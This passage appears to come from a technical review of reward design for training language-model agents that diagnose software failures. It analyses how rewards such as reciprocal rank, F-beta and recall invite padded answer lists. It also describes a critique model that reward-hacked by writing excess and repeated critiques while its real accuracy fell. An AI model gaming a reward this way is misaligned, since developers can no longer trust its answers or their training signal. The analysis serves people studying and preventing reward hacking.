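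If the candidates are fixed and the label is known, developers can train the probabilities directly on a proper score, without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that this reaches the same optimum with less noise. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a small model that chooses among given options, compared the two approaches in three runs each. Accuracy was about 72% with both, and ECE was slightly lower with reinforcement learning every time. An RCA agent would probably still need reinforcement learning for its searches, because there are no labels for which log to open next.

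### Ambiguous names and wrong labels

Probabilities are meaningful only if the grader can tell which answers refer to the same cause. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the reference list lacks a valid alternative name. In RCA, an investigator might give 0.25 to "payment service" and 0.20 to "payment pod", using both names for the same fault. If the grader recognises only the first, the investigator scores 0.85 bits worse than if it had put all 0.45 on that name. A grader that merges equivalent names, as ITBench-AA's does, should therefore add up their probabilities. A fixed list of candidates, all at the same level, avoids the problem.

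Several simultaneous faults are harder to handle because the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. The grader can ask for the probability that each service is at fault and score each one separately. Honest reporting is still optimal, but the answer no longer shows which faults occur together. In the earlier example, where A and B failed together with probability 0.6 and C failed alone with probability 0.4, the separate probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and an engineer can't tell from these numbers that A and B failed together.

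Wrong labels are especially damaging under the logarithmic score. Suppose an investigator gives 0.999 to the true root cause, one of twelve services, and divides the rest evenly among the others, but the label names another service. The forecast scores 9.8 bits below an even one, which cancels the gains from almost three correct diagnoses. If 5% of labels are wrong, the best policy is to state about 0.95 even when the evidence is conclusive, because forecasts are scored against the label, not the true cause.

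Developers can limit these losses by mixing each forecast with a small share of the even forecast before scoring it. With a share of 1%, no answer can score more than 6.6 bits below the even forecast. The flat spread over five services then has an expected gain of 0.46 bits instead of an infinite loss, compared with 1.11 bits for the posterior. Mixing makes the rule slightly improper, so the best probability to state for A is 0.454 instead of 0.45. The Brier score doesn't need this change because its loss can't exceed 2.

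### Calibrated without investigating

A proper score rewards an investigator for reporting its uncertainty accurately, but an investigator can do that by stating the base rates without reading anything. Whether a model learns to search depends on how much each search adds to the reward. Suppose all twelve services are equally likely to be the root cause at first, and three searches narrow the suspects to six, then three, then one. The table shows how much each one adds to the expected reward.

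| Suspects left | Logarithmic score (bits) | AC@1 or full Brier score | RLCR | Declining allowed, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 6 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 6 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |

RLCR adds almost no reward for the first search. If each search carries a penalty of 0.05, doing all three is well worth it, but a model that stops after the first earns less than if it hadn't searched. Early in training, when few investigations reach the end, the model could learn to report low confidence instead of searching. The threshold rule has the same problem because it adds no reward for the first two searches. The logarithmic score encourages early searches the most because it adds one bit each time the model halves the number of suspects.

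*Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement* (Shuford and Brown, 1974) compared students' incentive to study under a proper score and under ordinary multiple choice, and considered how prizes and pass marks might change their behaviour. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) combined a proper score with a mild penalty for long reasoning, so the developer still has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer investigation.

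Some RCA systems already estimate confidence. *PACE-LM* (2023) used prompting to obtain calibrated confidence for GPT-4's diagnoses of cloud incidents. *ARGUS* (2026), which investigates Kubernetes alerts, uses fixed rules to assign a confidence label rather than asking the model, because language models often misjudge their own confidence. The label depends on the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources consulted. It can warn an engineer that an investigation was thin, but it isn't a probability that the named cause is right, and a model trained to raise it could just make more tool calls.

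## What happened when models were trained on these scores

Most of the best lists and answers so far come from formulas, and a trained model may not find them. Zhang and colleagues trained ThinkFL, a small language model that investigates failures by calling search tools. Another team trained ORACL, which also decides how much computing capacity each service gets. Both teams used rewards that could favour longer lists, but neither reports how many causes its trained model lists or compares rewards that differ only in how they treat extra causes.

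None of the RCA training studies described here uses a reward called AC@k or Avg@k, although two use equivalent rewards. None of the studies measures hedging. The clearest example of a model learning to list too much comes from outside RCA.

### ThinkFL's first reward: reciprocal rank

Zhang and colleagues trained two open Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first taught the models to call tools, using a small set of example investigations generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Then they ran GRPO with reciprocal rank as the reward.

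Training on these scores didn't work. The 3B model's average reward stayed at about 0.38 throughout training. The 8B model's reward fell steadily, and its responses became shorter. After training, the models tended to answer after a single step. When they took several steps, the steps were often shallow or repetitive.

Zhang and colleagues describe the 8B result as reward hacking, because the model seemed to have learned to avoid complicated searches and give short, low-risk answers. But in reward hacking, the reward normally goes up while the quality that developers care about doesn't, and here the reward went down. If short answers had been a safe way to earn credit, the reward should have risen, or at least held steady. This looks more like failed training, although the falling reward alone doesn't show why it failed.

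There is no sign of shotgun listing either. The test system has 57 components (7 services, 44 pods and 6 nodes). If the 3B model had named one component per case and been right 38% of the time, adding the other 56 in random order would have raised its average reward to about 0.42 (derived). The reward was flat, so the model probably didn't learn to do this during training, though it may have been submitting long lists from the start.

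### The replacement reward

Zhang and colleagues concluded that reciprocal rank drops too sharply after first place to guide training, and designed a new reward with three parts:

reward = R + 0.2P − 0.2H

R depends on the rank of the true cause, P on the path of the investigation, and H on two kinds of bad entry in the list. R is the largest part. If r is the position of the true cause, counted from 0, then

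R = 1 − r/10 if r is 10 or less, and 1/10 otherwise

| Place of the true cause | Reciprocal rank | R |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Fifth | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Tenth | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Eleventh | 0.09 | 0 |
| Missing | 0 | 0.1 |

For the first ten places, R equals Avg@10, although Zhang and colleagues don't call it that. It therefore rewards extra names more than reciprocal rank does. In the twelve-service example, naming A alone has an expected R of 0.505, and the best list, with nine names, has 0.836. Hedging gains 0.33, compared with 0.18 under reciprocal rank. R also makes investigation less valuable, since establishing the cause for certain would add only 0.16, compared with 0.37 under reciprocal rank. These values are derived, like the others in this analysis of the reward.

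As the last two rows of the table show, the formula as printed oddly gives 0.1 for missing the cause altogether but 0 for listing it in eleventh place. The effect is small, since this removes the incentive to add a tenth name and slightly discourages an eleventh, but doesn't discourage the first nine. Giving 0 for a missing cause would be more sensible and would make R identical to Avg@10.

The path score P has a similar problem. Let L be the number of steps in the investigation and r now the step at which the true cause appears. Then

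P = r/(L − μ) if the true cause appears in the path, and L/10 if it doesn't

with a maximum of 1 in both cases. The tolerance μ lets the model take a few more steps after reaching the cause, to confirm it. The idea is that a good investigation ends near the cause, and that a long investigation is still useful when it doesn't find the cause.

Suppose the investigation takes ten steps and μ is 2. If the model reaches the true cause at step four and then moves away from it, P is 4/8, or 0.5. If it never reaches the cause, P is 1. With the 0.2 weight, the failed search receives 0.20 and the successful one receives 0.10. This gives a model a reason to keep searching on hard cases, which the models trained on reciprocal rank had stopped doing. But it rewards the number of steps, whether or not they were useful.

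The penalty H is the only part that concerns unwanted names:

H = λ₁ × (share of names absent from the path) + λ₂ × (share of names that are repeats)

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty because small models sometimes listed root causes they had never investigated, or listed the same component several times. A wrong name carries no penalty if the component appeared somewhere in the investigation.

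The penalties are based on shares of the list, so a model can reduce them by adding names that aren't penalized. With λ₁ = 1, if one of two listed names never appeared in the path, the deduction is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10. If the model adds eight names from the path, the deduction falls to 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.02. Longer investigations make this easier because they pass through more components that the model can list without penalty. Deducting a fixed amount for each unsupported name would prevent this.

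The penalty is also too small to discourage guessing. In the twelve-service example, suppose the model has checked only A. If it lists A to E, four of its five names are unsupported and it loses 0.16. But its expected R rises from 0.505 to 0.822, which more than offsets the penalty.

### What ThinkFL learned

The new reward was only one of several changes. Zhang and colleagues split training into three stages. In the first, they trained the model on 100 example investigations, then used reinforcement learning to reward a high R and well-formed tool calls. The second stage combined R with a bonus for investigating the same case in a new way. Only the third stage used the full reward.

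The bonus for new paths could have backfired, because in the printed procedure a new path to a wrong answer earns a larger bonus than a familiar path to the right one, though R is still higher for the right answer. In practice, the 3B model's average R rose from 0.35 to about 0.75 during the second stage, after an early setback, and its responses grew longer.

Across six test sets from the same shop system, the final 3B ThinkFL model ranked the true cause first in an average of 48.8% of cases, compared with 35.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the same tools. The gap was much smaller for placing the cause in the top ten (82.3% against 78.7%), so ThinkFL's advantage was mostly in ranking the cause higher.

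Comparing ThinkFL with its earlier version gives a different result. The table shows AC@1 and AC@5 after the first training stage and after all three, averaged over the six test sets and for the two sets where AC@5 rose most.

| Test set | AC@1, first stage | AC@1, all stages | AC@5, first stage | AC@5, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six | 36.1% | 48.8% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| A | 25.1% | 37.6% | 32.9% | 73.6% |
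| E | 32.2% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 76.4% |

On set E, the later training hardly changed how often the first answer was right, but it more than doubled how often the cause was in the top five. The model may have learned to submit longer lists, or it may have learned to search more widely, as the second stage was meant to teach, and so found more plausible candidates. AC@10 is higher than AC@5 on every test set, so the final lists sometimes had six or more candidates.

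Random padding can't explain the 41-percentage-point rise in AC@5 on set E, because four random names after a wrong first answer would add only about 5 points. The extra names must have come from the evidence or from knowledge of which components usually fail. Zhang and colleagues could narrow down the source by counting the names in each list before and after training and checking whether the same names keep appearing.

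ThinkFL could have learned the usual causes, since its training examples came from the same dataset as the tests. A separate test on Train Ticket is better evidence that it can diagnose faults. Zhang and colleagues set up a version with 41 services, injected ten types of fault, and ran ThinkFL without further training, so it couldn't have memorized which services tended to be at fault. It ranked the true cause first in 61.2% of cases, compared with 44.9% for mABC and 41.3% for RCAgent, two other language-model systems. Zhang and colleagues note that these faults were simpler and more localized than those in the main dataset.

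Some of the published MRRs can't be right. The reported MRR for ThinkFL on Train Ticket is 0.763, but the AC@k values in the same table allow at most 0.711, even if every cause is ranked as high as those values permit. The MRRs for mABC and RCAgent are impossible for the same reason. In the comparison of stages, ThinkFL's MRR on one test set is lower than its AC@1, which is also impossible because every correct first answer has a reciprocal rank of 1. The AC@k values on Train Ticket are at least consistent with one another, so they are safer to use.

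It is also unclear how much the new reward contributed. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy after each stage, but they didn't test the same three stages with reciprocal rank as the reward, or test the new reward without the path score or the penalties. They also varied the base model and the maximum number of search steps. Most of the benefit for the Llama model came from raising this limit from one to four, while a Qwen model of similar size gained little beyond two.

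Lee and colleagues later tested the released 8B version of ThinkFL on four datasets whose questions can ask for the component, the type of fault and the time it started. They added all three to the prompt and the answer format. ThinkFL's reward had covered only component names, and the model never gave a fault type or a time. It didn't answer any question completely.

### ORACL: F-beta with a bonus

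Bai, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *ORACL*, used a reward that charges for wrong names through F-beta. They chose a value of b above 1, which favours recall. The part of the reward that depends on the list is

a × pod score + (1 − a) × F-beta + bonus − d × (missed causes beyond a tolerance)

The pod score is the share of named pods that are at fault, and its weight, a, is small. The model gets the bonus if its list includes at least one true cause.

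Bai and colleagues write that a penalty in this reward discourages excessive guessing, but the only explicit penalty in the formula is for missed causes, which encourages guessing if anything. Wrong names lower the reward only through F-beta and the small pod score, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

The bonus can change which list is best. The expected rewards below are derived for the twelve-service example with b = 2 and a bonus of 0.3, ignoring the pod score.

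| List submitted | F2 alone | F2 with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.585 |
| A, B | 0.542 | 0.737 |
| A, B, C | 0.550 | 0.781 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.531 | 0.786 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.500 | 0.770 |
| all twelve | 0.313 | 0.613 |

The bonus lengthens the best list from three names to four. The fourth, D, has a probability of only 0.08, but including it gives the investigator another chance at the bonus. D is worth adding once the bonus is above about 0.23, and E once it is above about 0.63.

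If there is one true cause and the tolerance is zero, the penalty for missing it works like a larger bonus. For example, a bonus of 0.3 with a penalty of 0.4 has the same best list, A to E, as a bonus of 0.7. If the tolerance is one or more, the penalty never applies to a case with a single cause.

A trained model might not settle on these lists. Like GRPO, ORACL's training method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can push a model towards lists that are shorter or longer than the one the formula scores highest. The full reward also includes a deduction for long correct responses, which discourages lengthy reasoning, but a few extra names add little length.

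Bai and colleagues tested ORACL on recorded failures of a hotel reservation application. Its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.83, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for GPT-4o given the same prompts. These scores may not reflect how many causes ORACL lists. In the comparison with other RCA systems, Bai and colleagues counted only each method's most confident prediction, and ORACL's precision and recall were the same as in the GPT-4o comparison. A score based on one prediction would be the same whether the full list had one name or ten. None of the experiments isolates list length, for example by removing the bonus or changing b.

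### A model that learned to say too much

The clearest evidence that a recall reward leads to padding comes from models that judge other models' writing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which reads two answers to a question, critiques them and says which is better. The researchers wanted to reward good critiques as well as the right choice, so they compared the model's critiques with those of human reviewers.

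Wang and colleagues first used recall as the reward, meaning the share of the human reviewers' points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance got worse. This is reward hacking, and it closely resembles shotgun listing, because making more points can raise recall but never lower it. The paper reports this as an observation from the experiments and doesn't give the size of the effect.

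Recall was more accurate than F1 for judging a fixed set of critiques, but it was a worse reward once the model could change what it wrote. Before training, the researchers had tested several ways of judging critiques on 49 examples that people had already labelled. The most accurate was recall over all the human reviewers' points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching. It agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for F1.

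Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also counts how many of the model's points were irrelevant. For part of the work, they also used a second model trained to predict the reward when no human critique was available. In long training runs, the critique model learned to raise the reward another way, by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and the reward for critiques kept rising while the model chose the better answer less often.

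Repeating a correct point can raise F1 enough to earn credit. In the main experiments, a set of critiques earned credit if its F1 was above 0.5. Suppose the human reviewer made one point, and the model makes that point and two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is exactly 0.5, so the model gets no credit. If it repeats the correct point and the grader counts both copies, precision rises to 2/4 and F1 to 0.67, and the model gets full credit without saying anything new. This explanation is an inference, and the learned reward may have had weaknesses of its own.

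To counter repetition, the researchers told the grader to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. This is easier in RCA, where a grader can delete repeated names automatically. The recall results probably apply to RCA better than the repetition results do, because a model has fewer ways to disguise a repeat in a list of component names than in free text.

### Models that give one answer

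Other developers have avoided long lists by asking for a single answer. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called TeleLogs in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*. In it, a test vehicle drives through a simulated mobile network and its download speed drops. The model reads the measurements and antenna settings and picks one of eight causes, such as driving too fast or an antenna that tilts too far down. The reward is 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise, which is the same as AC@1.

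They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with worked examples, with GRPO, or with examples followed by GRPO.

| Model size | Before training | Examples only | GRPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.3% | 19.6% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| 7B | 12.1% | 48.4% | 39.2% | 87.0% |
| 32B | 18.9% | 49.5% | 91.3% | 95.9% |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these values. In one place it gives 80.4% for the 1.5B model with both kinds of training, and it says GRPO alone helped the 7B model more than examples did, which contradicts the percentages. It is still clear overall that GRPO alone was enough for the largest model, while the smaller ones needed examples first.

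Zhang and colleagues blamed ThinkFL's failed first attempt on the uneven steps of reciprocal rank, which leave most answers with little reward. These results cast some doubt on that explanation, because the 32B model went from 19% to 91% with a right-or-wrong reward, which is even coarser. ThinkFL's task was also harder, because the model had to choose a series of searches, while TeleLogs puts all the data in one prompt. ThinkFL's 3B and 8B models were also much smaller. Either difference could explain the failure just as well as the shape of the reward does.

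If one cause accounted for a fifth of the cases, a model that always chose it would score 20%, about the same as the 1.5B model trained with GRPO alone. Giving the same answer every time could not plausibly produce accuracy of 87% or more.

Sana and colleagues also checked for shortcuts by renumbering the causes and reordering the tables in the test questions. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.9% for the 1.5B model, from 87.0% to 78.0% for the 7B model and from 95.9% to 93.2% for the 32B model. The smaller models had evidently learned something about the layout as well as the faults. This test would not reveal base-rate guessing, because renumbering the causes doesn't change how common each one is.

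Lee and colleagues trained a 4B model on pairs of answers instead of a numerical reward. Their method, direct preference optimization, makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The two answers start from the same partial analysis but reach different conclusions, so the training concentrates on the final decision. The model gives one answer for each failure it is told to find, so it cannot hedge by adding candidates to a list.

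The training added three kinds of answer pairs one after another, which gives a rare view of how partial credit affects training. The last kind compared answers that were equally right or wrong on one item but differed on the others. Answers earned one point each for the right component and fault type, and a point or half a point for the start time, depending on how close it was. On the bank system, adding these pairs raised the share of completely correct answers from 47.1% to 48.7%, but lowered the share with the right component by 1.5 percentage points. On the online market, fault-type accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

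Partial credit can favour a combination of component and fault type that the investigator knows is false, as the earlier example of a network delay in payment showed. Lee and colleagues don't report how often their model did this. The rise in completely correct answers on the bank system suggests false combinations weren't a serious problem there. Another language model had checked the preferred answers and removed any that misread the evidence, which may have helped.

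Giving a reward for one right answer prevents padding but still rewards lucky guesses, which are more common when there are few options. In the study of critiques, the judging model had only two answers to choose between. Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons (26% on this measure), and a smaller judging model did so more often (44%). Correct answers with flawed reasoning almost never occurred in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right number.

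The same thing happens in RCA, even though it has more than two possible answers. On Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues found that in 33.1% of the Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of the Train Ticket cases, GPT-5 named the right component and fault type without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm its answer. Some of these answers may rest on sound inference from partial evidence. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce all of these answers as strongly as a complete diagnosis.
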